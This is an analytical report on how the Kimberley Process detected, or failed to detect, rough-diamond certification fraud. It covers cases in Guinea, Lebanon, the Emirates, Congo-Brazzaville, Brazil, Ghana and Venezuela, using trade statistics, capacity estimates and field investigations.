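*Alluvial Diamond Resource Potential and Production Capacity Assessment of Guinea* (Chirico, Malpeli and colleagues, 2012) estimates Guinea's capacity at 480,000 to 720,000 carats a year. The estimate draws on visits to mining sites, measurements of the gravel layers, and maps of the deposits made with satellite images and terrain models. The paper warns that the number of miners and the richness of the gravel vary from site to site, and that large gaps in the data remained. Because the calculation multiplies four uncertain numbers, their errors can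 compound. If each number were 20 per cent too low, the true capacity would be about 2.4 times the estimate.

The study is also not fully independent, because Guinea's mining ministry helped prepare it and one of its authors worked for the Antwerp diamond industry. But it is independent of Guinea's export figures, and that matters most for this purpose.

A capacity estimate can expose a country that reports mining far more diamonds than it could, but it can't catch smuggling that leaves reported production below the estimate. *Alluvial Diamond Resource Potential and Production Capacity Assessment of Ghana* (Chirico, Malpeli and colleagues, 2010) estimated that Ghana could produce 765,000 carats a year. Ghana reported 200,400 carats in 2025. If the 2010 estimate still holds, smugglers could add more than 500,000 foreign carats to Ghana's reported production without exceeding it. The gap between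 capacity and reported production could also mean that local miners are smuggling out stones the government never counted, but low demand or miners leaving for other work would explain it just as well.

### Guinea, Lebanon and the Emirates

Guinea is the clearest case of a country exporting more diamonds than it could have mined. It exported 3.1 million carats in 2008, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security* (2009). That is more than four times the top of the range that USGS later estimated for the country's production capacity, so even if the estimate was off by half, Guinea could not have mined it all. Global Witness (2009) put the increase in exports at 500 per cent in two years, which implies that Guinea had previously exported about half a million carats, well within what it could produce.

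The values were also odd. Guinea's exports averaged $22 a carat in 2008, close to the Democratic Republic of Congo's $26, while those of Guinea's neighbours Sierra Leone and Liberia averaged more than $200. These averages would have been a good reason to have experts examine the parcels, though they don't establish where the extra stones came from, since deposits differ even between neighbours.

The KP's nine-person team visited Guinea in August 2008 but barely left the capital. The KP did not act on the figures until November 2009, when its Plenary asked Guinea to rebuild its controls and stop any exports of suspicious origin. The Plenary also called for more work on the country's production capacity, which led to the USGS study. The geologists began fieldwork in April 2010 and published in 2012, four years after the exports they were meant to explain.

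Guinea's reported production has since fallen, to 229,000 carats in 2019, according to the Kimberley Process (KP) page *Guinea*, and to 46,000 in 2025. The surge of stones stopped, and pressure from the KP probably helped. But nobody seems to have established publicly where the stones came from, and the smugglers may have moved to another route.

Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates have no diamond mines, so every diamond they export must come from imports or existing stocks. The table compares them with the European Union, whose trade runs mainly through Antwerp. The 2025 import figures are from the Kimberley Process's *Global Summary*.

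| | 2024 imports | 2024 exports | 2025 imports | 2025 exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, million carats | 4.53 | 4.01 | 4.80 | 5.04 |
| Lebanon, $ per carat | 38 | 39 | 35 | 35 |
| Emirates, million carats | 83.1 | 85.7 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| Emirates, $ per carat | 88 | 115 | 78 | 104 |
| European Union, million carats | 37.6 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 |
| European Union, $ per carat | 117 | 108 | 112 | 107 |

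Global Witness (2005) had already reported in July 2005 that Lebanese customs recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Both countries were outside the KP by then, so they could trade with each other legally. But any of those stones still in Beirut when Lebanon rejoined could leave with valid KP certificates.

By 2009 campaigners had found that Lebanon was exporting significantly more gem-quality diamonds than it imported. A check on total weight could miss this if traders imported cheap industrial stones and exported the same weight of gems from somewhere else. Sorting errors could also produce the discrepancy, since the line between a poor gem and a good industrial stone is partly a matter of judgement. The campaigners said the KP had known for months and responded sluggishly. At its Johannesburg Plenary, the Kimberley Process (2013) accepted the report of a review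 visit to Lebanon. That report was not public, and the Plenary's public communiqué doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Lebanon's recent figures look unremarkable. It exported about 234,000 carats more than it imported in 2025, but in 2024 its imports exceeded its exports by more than twice that amount. Its imports and exports also have almost the same average value. Outsiders can't repeat the test that prompted concern in 2009, because the public tables don't separate gems from industrial stones.

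The Emirates' anomaly is much larger and is mostly in value. In 2025 diamonds entered the country at an average of $78 a carat and left at an average of $104, an increase of 32 per cent. In 2024 the increase was 31 per cent. Over the two years, exports were worth $4.7 billion more than imports. In the European Union, the average value per carat fell slightly between import and export.

Keeping the cheapest stones can't explain this, because the Emirates retained only a net 1.5 million carats in 2025, and even if those had been worthless, the rest would have cost an average of $80 a carat to import. Dealers in Dubai do add value by sorting mixed parcels into the assortments that cutters want, and they may have sold some better stones from stock. Exporters in producing countries may also declare low prices to related companies in Dubai, which then sell at the market price. That would move profits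 out of the producing country and reduce the tax it collects. Angola, for example, sent 79 per cent of its diamond exports to the Emirates in 2025, according to Rapaport's *Angola's Rough-Diamond Production Grows in 2025*.

Country totals can't show which explanation is right. That would require following individual parcels through Dubai and comparing the declared price on arrival with the price at the next sale. The Kimberley Process doesn't appear to have taken any public action over the gap, and its rules give it little reason to, because a certificate is meant to show only that diamonds don't finance rebels, not that their price is fair. The Emirates also has a seat on the KP's Working Group on Statistics, which would normally raise the question.

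## Republic of Congo, 2004: removed after a review of its export figures

In July 2004 the KP removed the Republic of Congo (Congo-Brazzaville), which was exporting about five million carats of rough diamonds a year and could not show where they came from. The country lies across the Congo River from the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), one of the world's leading diamond producers.

### Years of doubtful exports

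Congo-Brazzaville had almost no diamond mining, yet Belgium recorded importing 7.6 million carats from it in 1996. The figure fell to 71,000 carats in 1999 and rose to 5.4 million, worth $224 million, in 2001. Smuggling could explain these swings, which would be unlikely in a mining industry.

*Hard Currency* (2002), a Partnership Africa Canada paper, links the recovery to a change across the river in the DRC, where the government gave an Israeli company a monopoly on diamond exports in September 2000. Belgium recorded no diamonds from Congo-Brazzaville that August, but it recorded 1.2 million carats in October. Dealers who had lost their licences in the DRC were probably sending stones over the river. The monopoly can't be the whole explanation, because Belgium's imports kept growing after it ended in April 2001. Low taxes and lax rules in Brazzaville also attracted dealers, and some of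 the stones probably came from Angola. Others may never have passed through Brazzaville, since importers often lied to Belgian customs about origin. The paper recommended that the UN Security Council embargo Congo-Brazzaville's diamonds until auditors could establish where they came from.

The KP admitted Congo-Brazzaville in 2003 anyway. The country had passed the required regulations, but according to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth*, nobody assessed whether officials enforced them.

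### Five days in Brazzaville

From at least 2003 most of the country's diamonds went to Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, avoiding the stricter checks in Antwerp. Swiss officials saw that the declared values were too low and told the KP they were concerned, but said they could not refuse parcels with valid certificates. The DRC's government also complained to the KP's Canadian chair, according to a Kinshasa newspaper summarised in the *Press Review* of MONUC, the UN mission in the DRC.

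Smillie recounts that Tim Martin, who held the KP chair for Canada that year, went to Brazzaville and persuaded President Denis Sassou-Nguesso that the country needed a review to validate its continued membership. Abbey Chikane, a South African former chair of the KP, led a review mission there from 31 May to 4 June 2004. OODA Loop (2004) lists experts from Canada, Israel, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada among the mission's members.

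The government told the team that local miners, mainly in the Likouala region, had dug up all the diamonds it exported. The team chartered an aircraft and spent several hours checking this claim. It found no mining in Likouala, according to the October issue of *Other Facets* (2004), Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter. An Israeli firm had a contract to develop a mine elsewhere but had not started work.

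A flight of a few hours could easily miss some small diggings, but producing five million carats would have required a great many of them. The DRC exported about 27 million carats in 2003 and had an estimated 700,000 small-scale miners, according to the newsletter's June issue (*Other Facets* (2004)). At the same output per miner, Congo-Brazzaville would have needed about 130,000 miners. The true number would be higher, because companies with machinery dug part of the DRC's total.

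### The material balance

The October newsletter gives the country's exports and estimated capacity. These are enough for a simple material balance, which compares what a country exports with what it mines and imports.

| Congo-Brazzaville, 2003 | Carats |
|---|---|
| Estimated production capacity | 55,000 |
| Documented imports | 0 |
| Exports | 5,000,000 |
| Production plus imports, minus exports | −4,945,000 |

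About 99 per cent of the exports had no documented source. Other accounts differ slightly. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) gives production of about 50,000 carats and exports of four to five million, while the Associated Press reported exports of 5.2 million. Even on the combination of figures most favourable to the government, the country exported more than 70 times what it could mine.

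Old stocks can't explain the gap, because the country would have had to stockpile 90 years of production to export that much in one year. A poor estimate of capacity can't explain it either, because even if true capacity were ten times the estimate, 89 per cent of the exports would still be unexplained.

The government made the discrepancy unusually easy to see by saying that all the stones were local while reporting no production to the KP. If it had reported mining five million carats, its own figures would have balanced, and only the outside estimate of capacity and the search for mines would have exposed the fraud. Comparing its export figures with importing countries' records would not have helped much, because the parcels had genuine certificates.

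The declared prices were a further warning. Balint-Kurti's *Smuggled African diamonds entering market through UAE and Switzerland, investigators say* quotes the mission's confidential report, obtained by the Associated Press. Shippers had declared stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the average market price for rough diamonds was $75.90. Even the DRC's exports, which include many cheap stones, averaged about $24 a carat in 2003. The investigators suspected officials of evading taxes and hiding revenue. The Republic of Congo declared total exports of $53.8 million from April 2003 to May 2004. If it shipped at a steady 5.2 million carats a year, that was roughly $9 a carat, so the parcels that went elsewhere must have had higher declared prices.

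The mission concluded that "no guarantee can be provided" that the stones were conflict-free, though it did not trace any of them to rebels. This standard required the exporting government to account for its diamonds. The KP did not have to show who had mined them, which would have been nearly impossible with parcels of mixed stones.

### Removal by chair's notice

On 9 July, five weeks after the team left, Martin sent members a "Chair's Notice" with a new list of Participants that left out Congo-Brazzaville. The country had lost its membership and would have to be readmitted, though news reports called this a suspension.

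The core document contains no procedure for removing a member. Smillie traces the method to 2003, when the KP checked every member's laws and paperwork, and "dropped from the list" became a euphemism for removal. The KP dropped nine countries that year, including Brazil and Norway, and Lebanon in April 2004, all because of problems with their laws or documents. The Republic of Congo had the right laws, but the KP removed it for failing to apply them, which Global Witness called an important precedent.

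A chair's notice only stops trade if governments act on it. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1459/2004* (2004) cites Martin's notice as the reason for removing the country from the European Union's list. The regulation took effect on 17 August, 39 days after the notice. The delay probably mattered little, because the mines minister, Philippe Mvouo, had told parliament on 5 August that the country had halted all diamond exports. Reuters reported his speech in a story attached to the US Senate Finance Committee's *Conflict diamonds law* (2004).

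Louis-Marie Djama, an official at Mvouo's ministry, had at first called the removal "arbitrary" and said that nobody had informed him of it (Robinson 2004, *KP Suspends RoC Membership Over Diamond Smuggling*). He also accused the DRC and other members of conspiring against his country (Balint-Kurti 2004, *Congo Suspended From World*). His case was weak on the substance, and Mvouo soon undermined it by admitting that the country's small-scale miners were neither organised nor controlled. His complaint about procedure was more reasonable. The Kimberley Process (2004) acknowledged in a report to the UN that its membership committee had authority only to assess applicants. The committee therefore had no formal role in advising the chair on a member that broke the rules. In October the Plenary changed the committee's terms and required the chair to seek its advice in such cases.

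Diamonds seemed to be returning to legal channels in the DRC. Its exports rose by 30 per cent between 10 and 30 July, according to the October newsletter, and the KP put the increase at $20 million a month. That amount is plausible, since 5.2 million carats a year would be worth $18 million a month at about $41 a carat, the average price Belgium had recorded for Brazzaville's stones in 2001. But a few weeks of exports are weak evidence, and production from riverbeds normally rises after the rains end in April. The Republic of Congo could also still trade legally with Lebanon, another country outside the KP, after its removal.

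### Forty months outside

The committee set conditions for readmission in September 2004, and the government promised to meet them. According to the Kimberley Process (2007) report to the UN, the country had to revise its legislation, strengthen its internal controls and obtain an independent estimate of production. Smillie describes the estimate as a third-party survey of the country's geological potential for diamonds. The capacity method that French geologists developed there in 2006 presumably served this purpose.

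The survey was the most useful condition, because it would make a repeat of the five-million-carat fraud obvious.

Another team visited in 2007 and found significant progress, according to the NZ Herald. Karel Kovanda, who chaired the KP for the European Commission that year, credited the government with "a very serious domestic effort" in an interview with Deibert (2007, *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend*). The Brussels Plenary approved the country's return on 8 November 2007, according to the Kimberley Process's (2007) final communiqué. Kovanda said that readmission came only at the last minute (The Namibian's *Congo readmitted to Kimberley Process against blood diamonds*).

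Rejoining was harder than being removed, because the chair alone had removed the Republic of Congo with a notice, but any Participant could have blocked its return in the Plenary. This gave the KP considerable leverage over the reforms.

### Why the KP acted

The case shows that a scheme without inspectors could catch a member and exclude it within weeks. Several favourable circumstances coincided, so we can't be sure which of them made this possible, but the events before and after the review give some indication.

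The size of the discrepancy helped, since it left the government without a plausible defence, but size alone had not been enough to bring action. Belgium's import figures for Congo-Brazzaville had looked absurd since the mid-1990s, and campaigners had published them in 2002, yet the KP still let the country join. The KP also took over a year to respond to Guinea's implausible exports in 2008.

The government's consent to the mission also mattered. Venezuela, by contrast, kept review teams out for years. Sassou-Nguesso may have agreed partly because Martin had linked the review to continued membership, so refusing was risky too. The state also had little revenue to protect, since diamond taxes brought in between $368,000 and $736,000 a year by Mvouo's account. Officials who profited privately had far more to lose, but Martin did not need their consent.

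The effect of Martin's energy is harder to separate from the other factors. Global Witness praised Canada's leadership, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* warned that future chairs might be less aggressive. Two years later, Partnership Africa Canada's *Killing Kimberley?* argued that the case showed the KP "has teeth if it cares to use them", which makes the removal sound mainly a matter of will. But Martin also had a powerful ally in the DRC, which exported $642 million of diamonds in 2003 and was losing stones and tax revenue to its neighbour. Most smuggling cases lack a victim with that much influence and such a clear reason to complain.

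With the chair's notice, the KP could act before the next Plenary on 27 October. Congo-Brazzaville could have exported another 1.5 million carats by then, and its delegates could have blocked a decision at the meeting. But the notice worked only because importing governments accepted it. The British government told Parliament that it supported the expulsion (Hansard, 2004), and *WDC Endorses Kimberley Process Chair Decision on RoC* (IDEX Online, 2004) reported that the World Diamond Council endorsed it within eleven days. If India or the Emirates had rejected Martin's authority, the KP would have faced the same dispute without a formal way to settle it.

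The other members also had little to lose by agreeing. The country's declared exports were worth about 0.2 per cent of a world trade of more than $20 billion a year. By weight, they equalled about 3 per cent of the diamonds mined worldwide, but almost all of those stones came from elsewhere, and dealers could buy them in Kinshasa with a DRC certificate. Removing a country that really mined five million carats would have deprived its customers of a source of supply and its miners of their legal market, and other governments would have had much stronger reasons to object.

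## Brazil and Ghana, 2005 to 2007: false origins found by outside investigators

The Republic of Congo had almost no diamond mines, so a single flight was enough to undermine its government's account. Brazil and Ghana were harder to check because both have real diamond fields, and stones with false papers made up only part of their exports. People from outside the KP exposed the problem there by tracing particular parcels, dealers and mines.

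### Why Brazilian exporters invented miners

Brazil's mining department (DNPM in Portuguese) issued KP certificates only for diamonds from a legally registered mining claim. But unlicensed hand-miners, called *garimpeiros*, dug some 80 to 90 per cent of the country's diamonds, according to Partnership Africa Canada's *Fugitives and Phantoms* (2006). Dealers who bought from them could not honestly export those stones.

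So the dealers falsified the paperwork. Some inflated the weights on receipts from genuine claims or passed the stones off as production from their own mines. Others registered new claims in the names of people who had never mined anything. The DNPM looked for an unbroken chain of receipts leading back to a claim and rarely checked further. It did not telephone the companies named on the receipts or ask whether the claims could contain diamonds.

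### Following Certificate 64

In August 2004 the DNPM issued Certificate 64 for 6,877 carats that an exporter in Belo Horizonte was sending to Dubai. The receipts told this story:

| Step | Date in 2004 | Value | Per carat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner sells to a first company | From 7 July | $261,000 | $38 |
| First company sells to the exporter | From 30 July | $982,000 | $143 |
| Exporter invoices a buyer in Dubai | About 9 August | $2,969,000 | $432 |
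| DNPM certifies the parcel | 19 August | $983,000 | $143 |

The certified value was a third of the invoice amount, which alone should have raised questions. The dates were also odd, since the DNPM had approved the miner's two claims only on 30 June, a week before he supposedly began selling diamonds from them.

Investigators from Partnership Africa Canada visited the claims and saw no sign that anyone had ever mined there. The group reported this in May 2005 and returned in February 2006. One claim lay far from the river, where geologists saw almost no chance of finding diamonds. The other had a single old test pit, 20 metres square and about 1.5 metres deep, with trees growing in it. Even at half a carat per cubic metre, a yield unheard of in the area, the pit's 600 cubic metres of earth would have produced 300 carats. At that yield, producing 6,877 carats would have required a pit about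 23 times as large.

The investigators then checked the people on the receipts. They found the first company's owners in the state commercial registry. Its managing partner said the company made mineral pigments for the steel industry, had never bought or sold a diamond, and had been having trouble with forged receipts. The miner was a motorcycle courier from São Paulo who had died in July 2001, almost three years before the first sale recorded in his name.

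The DNPM's own yearbook ranked the dead man as Brazil's sixth-largest diamond producer in 2004. It ranked a man with one 20-hectare claim fourth, with 16 per cent of national production. The investigators reached that claim by river, because a rancher had blocked the road, and found a steep, rocky outcrop that nobody had mined. The supposed owner was probably a victim of identity theft. A Brazilian newspaper used tax records to identify him as an occasional waiter whose registered address was a homeless shelter.

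An official could have done this without advanced technology or legal powers, by starting with the yearbook's ten largest producers and asking to see their mines.

### Denial, arrests and an apology

Before publishing, Partnership Africa Canada took its evidence to the DNPM's chief in the state of Minas Gerais. He replied that little could be done now that the diamonds had left the country. After publication, the department wrote to the KP chair alleging errors in the report, but did not name any.

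At the Moscow Plenary in November 2005, Brazil's delegation presented an inspection report with photographs of pits and loading ramps. The photographs showed a neighbouring claim unconnected to Certificate 64. The report's map marked the two relevant claims as untouched, but a delegate would have had to compare the claim numbers to notice the discrepancy.

Brazil's prosecutors took the accusations more seriously. On 10 February 2006, nearly 260 federal police and 50 tax agents searched 34 premises. The man who had written the inspection report, by then head of the DNPM in Minas Gerais, was among those arrested and lost his job. Prosecutors later charged 14 people with KP fraud, according to Global Witness.

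Brazil halted exports that month and held an internal inquiry. According to Other Facets' *Brazilian Diamond Exports Resumed* (2006), the inquiry found that 49 of the 147 certificates Brazil had issued since joining the KP, or one third, were fraudulent and covered an estimated $46 million of diamonds. Partnership Africa Canada had traced about a quarter of 2004 production to the two phantom miners and guessed that half of all certificates were false.

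The fraudulent share may have been more than one third by value. The DNPM put diamond sales in 2004 at about $20 million, so at that rate Brazil would have exported about $50 million in the two and a half years before it stopped exporting. Either the fraudulent parcels were much larger than the honest ones, or the inquiry valued them at market prices that exporters had not declared.

A KP review team first visited Brazil in June 2006, 13 months after the first report and four months after the arrests. The same month, at a KP meeting in Botswana, Brazil formally apologised to Partnership Africa Canada. Brazil resumed exports in September, before the KP had finalised its review.

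The new rules relied mainly on computers. Many diggers had neither internet access nor legal title to the land they worked, so they still could not sell legally, and dealers still had a reason to forge papers. Partnership Africa Canada had proposed that Brazil instead certify stones by region, with help from local miners' cooperatives, whose members knew who was digging where.

Most of the hidden stones were probably Brazilian. Police believed some came from Indigenous reserves, where mining was illegal, and some from Africa. UN experts met the investigators in July 2006 and concluded there was no hard evidence of African stones. Brazil's fraud may therefore have involved no conflict diamonds as the KP defines them. But as Global Witness pointed out, the same false certificates could just as easily have covered conflict diamonds from abroad.

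### Two teams look at Ghana

Ghana was suspected of exporting diamonds from neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, which was in a civil war. Rebels called the Forces nouvelles held the north of that country, including the diamond fields around Séguéla and Tortiya. In November 2005 Global Witness published evidence that Ivorian stones were leaving through neighbouring countries, and in December the UN Security Council banned exports of Ivorian diamonds. A KP review team visited Ghana and Togo, also in December.

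The Security Council also had its own investigators, a Group of Experts who monitored its sanctions on Côte d'Ivoire. *Report of the Group of Experts* (Vines, de Bruycker and colleagues, 2006) describes their work and findings.

| | KP review team | UN Group of Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 2005; KP visits then usually took about three days | Mid-March to mid-August 2006 |
| Countries | Ghana and Togo | 24, including Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and the main trading centres |
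| Basis for access | The host's invitation | A Security Council mandate, plus permission from the rebels to visit their mines |
| Usual evidence | The government's account of its controls, with some field visits | Export records, mine visits, interviews with dealers, police information |
| Report | Still a draft after eight months | Submitted in August, published in October |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the KP team, which was sent to review a government's controls, while the UN group was sent to find sanctions breakers. But the UN group had only five members, who also had to investigate arms shipments, military helicopters and cocoa revenues. Their mandate did not always get them access, either. One dealer in Séguéla said he kept his diamonds in a safe in Abidjan and refused to let them see it.

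Their greatest advantage was being able to follow the trade across borders. They interviewed dealers in Séguéla and learned from Belgian police that an Antwerp trader who exported from Ghana was still in regular telephone contact with Côte d'Ivoire. Police had also found identity documents of Séguéla dealers in the files of Antwerp companies. Two Belgian brokers who had specialised in Ivorian stones before the war had moved to Ghana and become its largest exporters. A KP team that visited only Ghana and Togo could hardly have made these connections.

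The UN experts also had time to go back with questions. They collected data in May 2006 from the Precious Minerals Marketing Company (PMMC), the state company that marketed Ghana's diamonds and inspected them before export, and returned in July. PMMC had registered 19 buying agents, yet an average of 70 people a year had been selling to its licensed exporters. Its valuers had flagged five parcels of suspicious origin since 2003, and PMMC had returned all five to their owners without reporting them. Its managers did not believe that foreign stones had entered the system, but conceded that they couldn't prove that none had.

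In the mining town of Akwatia, people without valid licences offered the experts rough diamonds for sale.

Smillie later wrote that the KP team had missed the smuggling. The Kimberley Process (2006) told the UN that its review had also raised the possibility that Ivorian stones were passing through Ghana. The team may have noticed something in December, or added the point once the UN findings were known. Either way, the KP took no action against Ghana based on its own review before the UN experts reported.

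### How many Ivorian stones?

KP specialists joined the UN experts on a trip to the Ivorian diamond fields in April 2006, where they measured the pits and estimated annual output at 114,515 to 213,545 carats. Using pre-war prices of $80 to $110 a carat, the UN experts valued Côte d'Ivoire's entire output at between $9.2 million and $23.5 million a year. They said that the stones left through both Ghana and Mali, and did not estimate how many took each route. Campaigners often quoted a figure of $23 million a year, and *Other Facets*, for example, gave it as the possible value of conflict diamonds that Ghana had exported as its own.

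Ghana's trade figures give a rough idea of the possible share. Its exports rose from 627,000 carats in 2000 to just over a million in 2005, and their average value almost doubled, from $17 to $33 a carat. The UN experts found this hard to explain because Ghana's known deposits were running out. But most of the increase in weight came before the Ivorian war began in late 2002, by which time exports had reached 969,000 carats. The experts suspected that stones from Liberia, under UN sanctions since 2001, had also contributed to the increase.

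The rise in value fits the Ivorian explanation better, because it came mostly after 2002 and Ivorian stones were similar in size to Ghana's but of higher quality. Suppose that Ghana's own stones kept their 2002 value of $20.88 a carat, and that Ivorian stones caused the whole increase to $33.42 in 2005. Then:

Ivorian share = (33.42 − 20.88) ÷ (Ivorian price − 20.88)

At Ivorian prices of $80 to $110, the share is 14 to 21 per cent, or 143,000 to 215,000 carats. That would be most or all of Côte d'Ivoire's estimated output, leaving little for Mali. Ivorian stones could therefore account for much of the increase, but probably not all.

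PMMC gave two other explanations, that Ghanaian diamonds once smuggled into Côte d'Ivoire were now staying in Ghana and that competition among buyers had raised prices.

The firmest evidence of a false origin came from a single parcel that officials in Dubai stopped in July 2006, after a visit from the UN experts. The parcel had an official Ghanaian certificate, but the officials examined the stones and concluded that they were not from Ghana. De Bruycker, Dietrich and colleagues (2006) wrote in a December update, *Report of the Group of Experts*, that they had learned informally that Dubai then released the parcel to the importer. They thought it should have gone to judicial investigators. Stones could therefore still reach the market after an importing authority caught a false certificate.

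### Three months to tighten controls

The UN published the findings on 5 October 2006. Ghanaian officials strongly denied them when the experts visited on 17 October. At the end of the month Botswana, the KP's chair, sent an envoy, who judged the findings credible. The Plenary met in Gaborone from 6 to 9 November.

The Plenary concluded only that there "may be credible indications" of non-compliance, but it attached firm conditions:

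- Ghana had three months to carry out an agreed plan to strengthen its controls.
- During that time it could export diamonds only under outside expert oversight, which the World Diamond Council provided.
- A review mission would check the results by 28 February 2007.
- If the mission was not satisfied, Ghana could face suspension.

Campaigners had asked Ghana to stop all diamond exports until the KP had approved its controls, and Amnesty International (2006) continued to call for suspension after the meeting. Supervised exports would let honest miners keep selling while inspectors looked for foreign stones, but the inspectors came from the diamond industry, whose members buy the stones.

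The mission arrived on 26 March 2007, almost a month late, according to Ghana Eye's *KP Review Mission Arrives in Ghana* (2007). Canada led it, with members from the European Community, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the World Diamond Council and Global Witness (European Commission, 2007). The World Diamond Council was therefore helping to judge a programme in which its own experts had carried out the inspections. Global Witness, which had criticised Ghana, was a useful counterweight.

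### What the oversight found

In June 2007, unnamed European Union officials told the Associated Press that the review had found no evidence of systemic smuggling. Experts had compared photographs of diamonds for the review, according to the AP story, which MyJoyOnline carried.

This finding was reassuring about Ghana's exports in early 2007, but it is much weaker evidence about 2005. The experts examined parcels exported in January and February, when dealers in Accra knew that inspectors were looking, so a sensible smuggler would have used another route.

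The method also had limits. KP specialists were developing "footprints", charts of how many stones of each size a deposit yields. A footprint works only on unsorted stones, and dealers almost always sorted Ivorian diamonds before export. As late as November 2006, the industry had no digital photographs of typical Ivorian production for comparison.

Exports for the whole of 2007 are harder to interpret. Ghana sold 865,612 carats for $27.86 million that year, according to IMPACT (2017), the later name of Partnership Africa Canada. That was 148,000 carats less than in 2005, roughly the quantity of Ivorian stones in the calculation above. But if inspectors had removed that many stones worth $80 or more a carat, the average value of the rest should have fallen to $25 a carat or less, and it was $32, only 4 per cent below the 2005 average.

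Perhaps Ghana's exports had never included many Ivorian stones, or some were still getting through. Rising diamond prices could also have hidden their removal. The 2007 figures weaken the case that Ghana had been laundering most of Côte d'Ivoire's output, but they don't show that the parcels Ghana exported before the inspectors came were free of Ivorian stones.

The November 2007 Plenary praised Ghana for licensing miners and collecting accurate production data. It replaced the close supervision with what the Kimberley Process called a risk-based approach, and the World Diamond Council continued its support.

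Meanwhile, Ivorian mining continued. On a flight over Séguéla in November 2006, the UN experts saw a new pit in heavy use. They also found significant smuggling to Mali, which was not a KP member, so the KP could take no action against it. In October 2007 Global Witness cited recent UN reports that Ivorian stones were still leaving the country. The Gaborone measures may have closed one route without reducing the rebels' income by much.

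### When the certifier is deceived or complicit

In both countries, an authority issued genuine certificates for stones it could not vouch for, but the reasons differed. The UN experts described Ghana's PMMC as careless and did not accuse its staff of joining in the smuggling. In Brazil, forged receipts deceived the DNPM, and police also suspected exporters of corrupting officials.

The right remedy depends on this distinction. Training, licensing and better records can help an authority that traders have deceived, and Ghana accepted all three, but they do little about an official who wants the false certificates to go through. Such an official can also mislead reviewers, as the photographs in Moscow show.

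Reviewers can't easily use the paperwork to tell the two apart, because a file of forged receipts looks equally complete in either case. They need evidence from outside the authority's control, such as a visit to a mine they chose themselves, a call to the company named on a receipt, or police information from the importing country. A review visit that follows the host's programme and examines the host's procedures may provide none of this.

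Defenders of the KP could reply that it did correct itself. It put Ghana's exports under supervision five weeks after the UN published its evidence, despite Ghana's denials and the need for consensus. Partnership Africa Canada had gone to the plenary in Gaborone warning that the scheme might collapse, but then revised its report to say that much of its pessimism had been misplaced and that the KP was "flexible and responsive enough to deal with crisis". Smillie, its research coordinator, said the meeting had addressed the issues constructively, according to Rapaport's *Botswana Plenary Helps Rejuvenate KP Commitments*.

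The reply is mostly right about Ghana. The KP had a solution short of expulsion and acted before anyone had proved how many stones were involved.

It is much weaker for Brazil, where the KP had detailed evidence from May 2005 but accepted a year of delay while the accused department investigated itself. Brazilian police and prosecutors forced the correction.

The reply also depends on outsiders investigating. The UN experts went to Ghana because the Security Council had imposed sanctions on its neighbour, and most KP members have no such investigators nearby. Brazil had prosecutors willing to pursue a government department. In its own three-year review, which the Gaborone Plenary endorsed, the KP admitted that its visits lacked the time for "penetrating research" and would have missed some cases of weak or total non-compliance.

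Outside evidence didn't always produce a quick response either. In April 2006 Partnership Africa Canada reported that a significant share of Guyana's diamonds had crossed at least one border illegally before exporters presented them for certification. The group had timed the report to help a KP review team due in Guyana that June. By October the team had not finished its review, and neither the KP nor Guyana's government had responded to the report's findings.

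## Venezuela from 2005: a member that stopped reporting

Unlike Brazil and Ghana, which certified diamonds they could not vouch for, Venezuela stopped issuing KP certificates in 2005, although its miners kept digging. It then stopped answering the KP's letters. The KP took three years to respond in any way, and Venezuela is still a member.

### Two years without an answer

Three Venezuelan ministries issued KP regulations in May 2003, and for about a year the country submitted its statistics on time. In January 2005 the government split its energy and mines ministry in two and gave responsibility for diamonds to a new ministry for basic industry and mining. The KP lost contact with Venezuela soon afterwards and received no statistics after the first quarter, according to Other Facets' *Venezuela Shames Kimberley* (2008). That is the fullest account of the affair, though its publisher, Partnership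 Africa Canada, was a party to the dispute.

Venezuela explained only much later why it had stopped issuing certificates. José Khan, a central bank director, said in Reuters' *Venezuela to rejoin global group fighting conflict diamonds* (2016) that the country couldn't verify that its diamonds were legitimate. If that is true, the officials were right to stop, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the KP.

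Venezuela's failure to report hardly stood out at first. Before the Moscow Plenary in November 2005, Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada listed ten members with missing, incomplete or otherwise faulty data, including China and Venezuela, and an eleventh, Tanzania, that had sent nothing. Together they made up about a quarter of the membership. A year later the Kimberley Process (KP) told the UN that every Participant had submitted statistics for 2005. Either the KP counted Venezuela's first-quarter data as a submission, or Venezuela had filed late without the campaigners hearing of it, or the KP was wrong.

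Partnership Africa Canada pointed out in 2006 that Venezuela was also one of only three members that had not invited a review visit. The KP's committees on monitoring, statistics and membership all wrote to Caracas and asked Venezuelan embassies to pass on their concern, but nobody replied.

### What investigators saw at the border

Partnership Africa Canada sent its own team to Venezuela in October 2006 and published the findings as *The Lost World* the next month, just before the Gaborone Plenary. Other Facets' *Diamond Controls in Venezuela* (2006) summarises the main finding, that the country mined an estimated 150,000 carats a year, all of which was smuggled out.

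The team watched miners work around Icabarú, in the south, and surveyed diamond dealers in Santa Elena de Uairén, a town near the borders with Brazil and Guyana. It found more illicit buyers trading openly in Ciudad Bolívar. Most of the stones went through Santa Elena into Brazil and on to Guyana, where official exports had risen steeply. According to Diamond World, the group blamed high taxes, ineffective currency controls and incompetent officials for driving dealers underground, and said attempts to stop illegal mining had led only to violence.

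The estimate of 150,000 carats is uncertain, and "all of it" assumes that nobody was stockpiling stones or cutting them locally. But whatever the exact number, a sizeable mining industry with no recorded exports for more than a year needed explaining.

### Promises and a missed date

The Gaborone Plenary decided to send a review mission to Venezuela as soon as possible. A mission needs the host's consent, so the decision only gave the KP another request to make. Karel Kovanda, who chaired the KP for the European Commission in 2007, went to the United Nations but couldn't get a meeting with the Venezuelan delegation. According to Other Facets, the Commission meanwhile told Partnership Africa Canada that it should never have published its report.

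An Angolan delegate, Alberto Fançony, finally reached the Venezuelan government in June 2007, when he made a detour to the country on his way to a KP meeting in Brussels. He persuaded the vice minister of mines, Iván Hernández, to attend the meeting. Hernández said that Venezuela had produced no diamonds for more than a year, and that a mission to check this would infringe its sovereignty.

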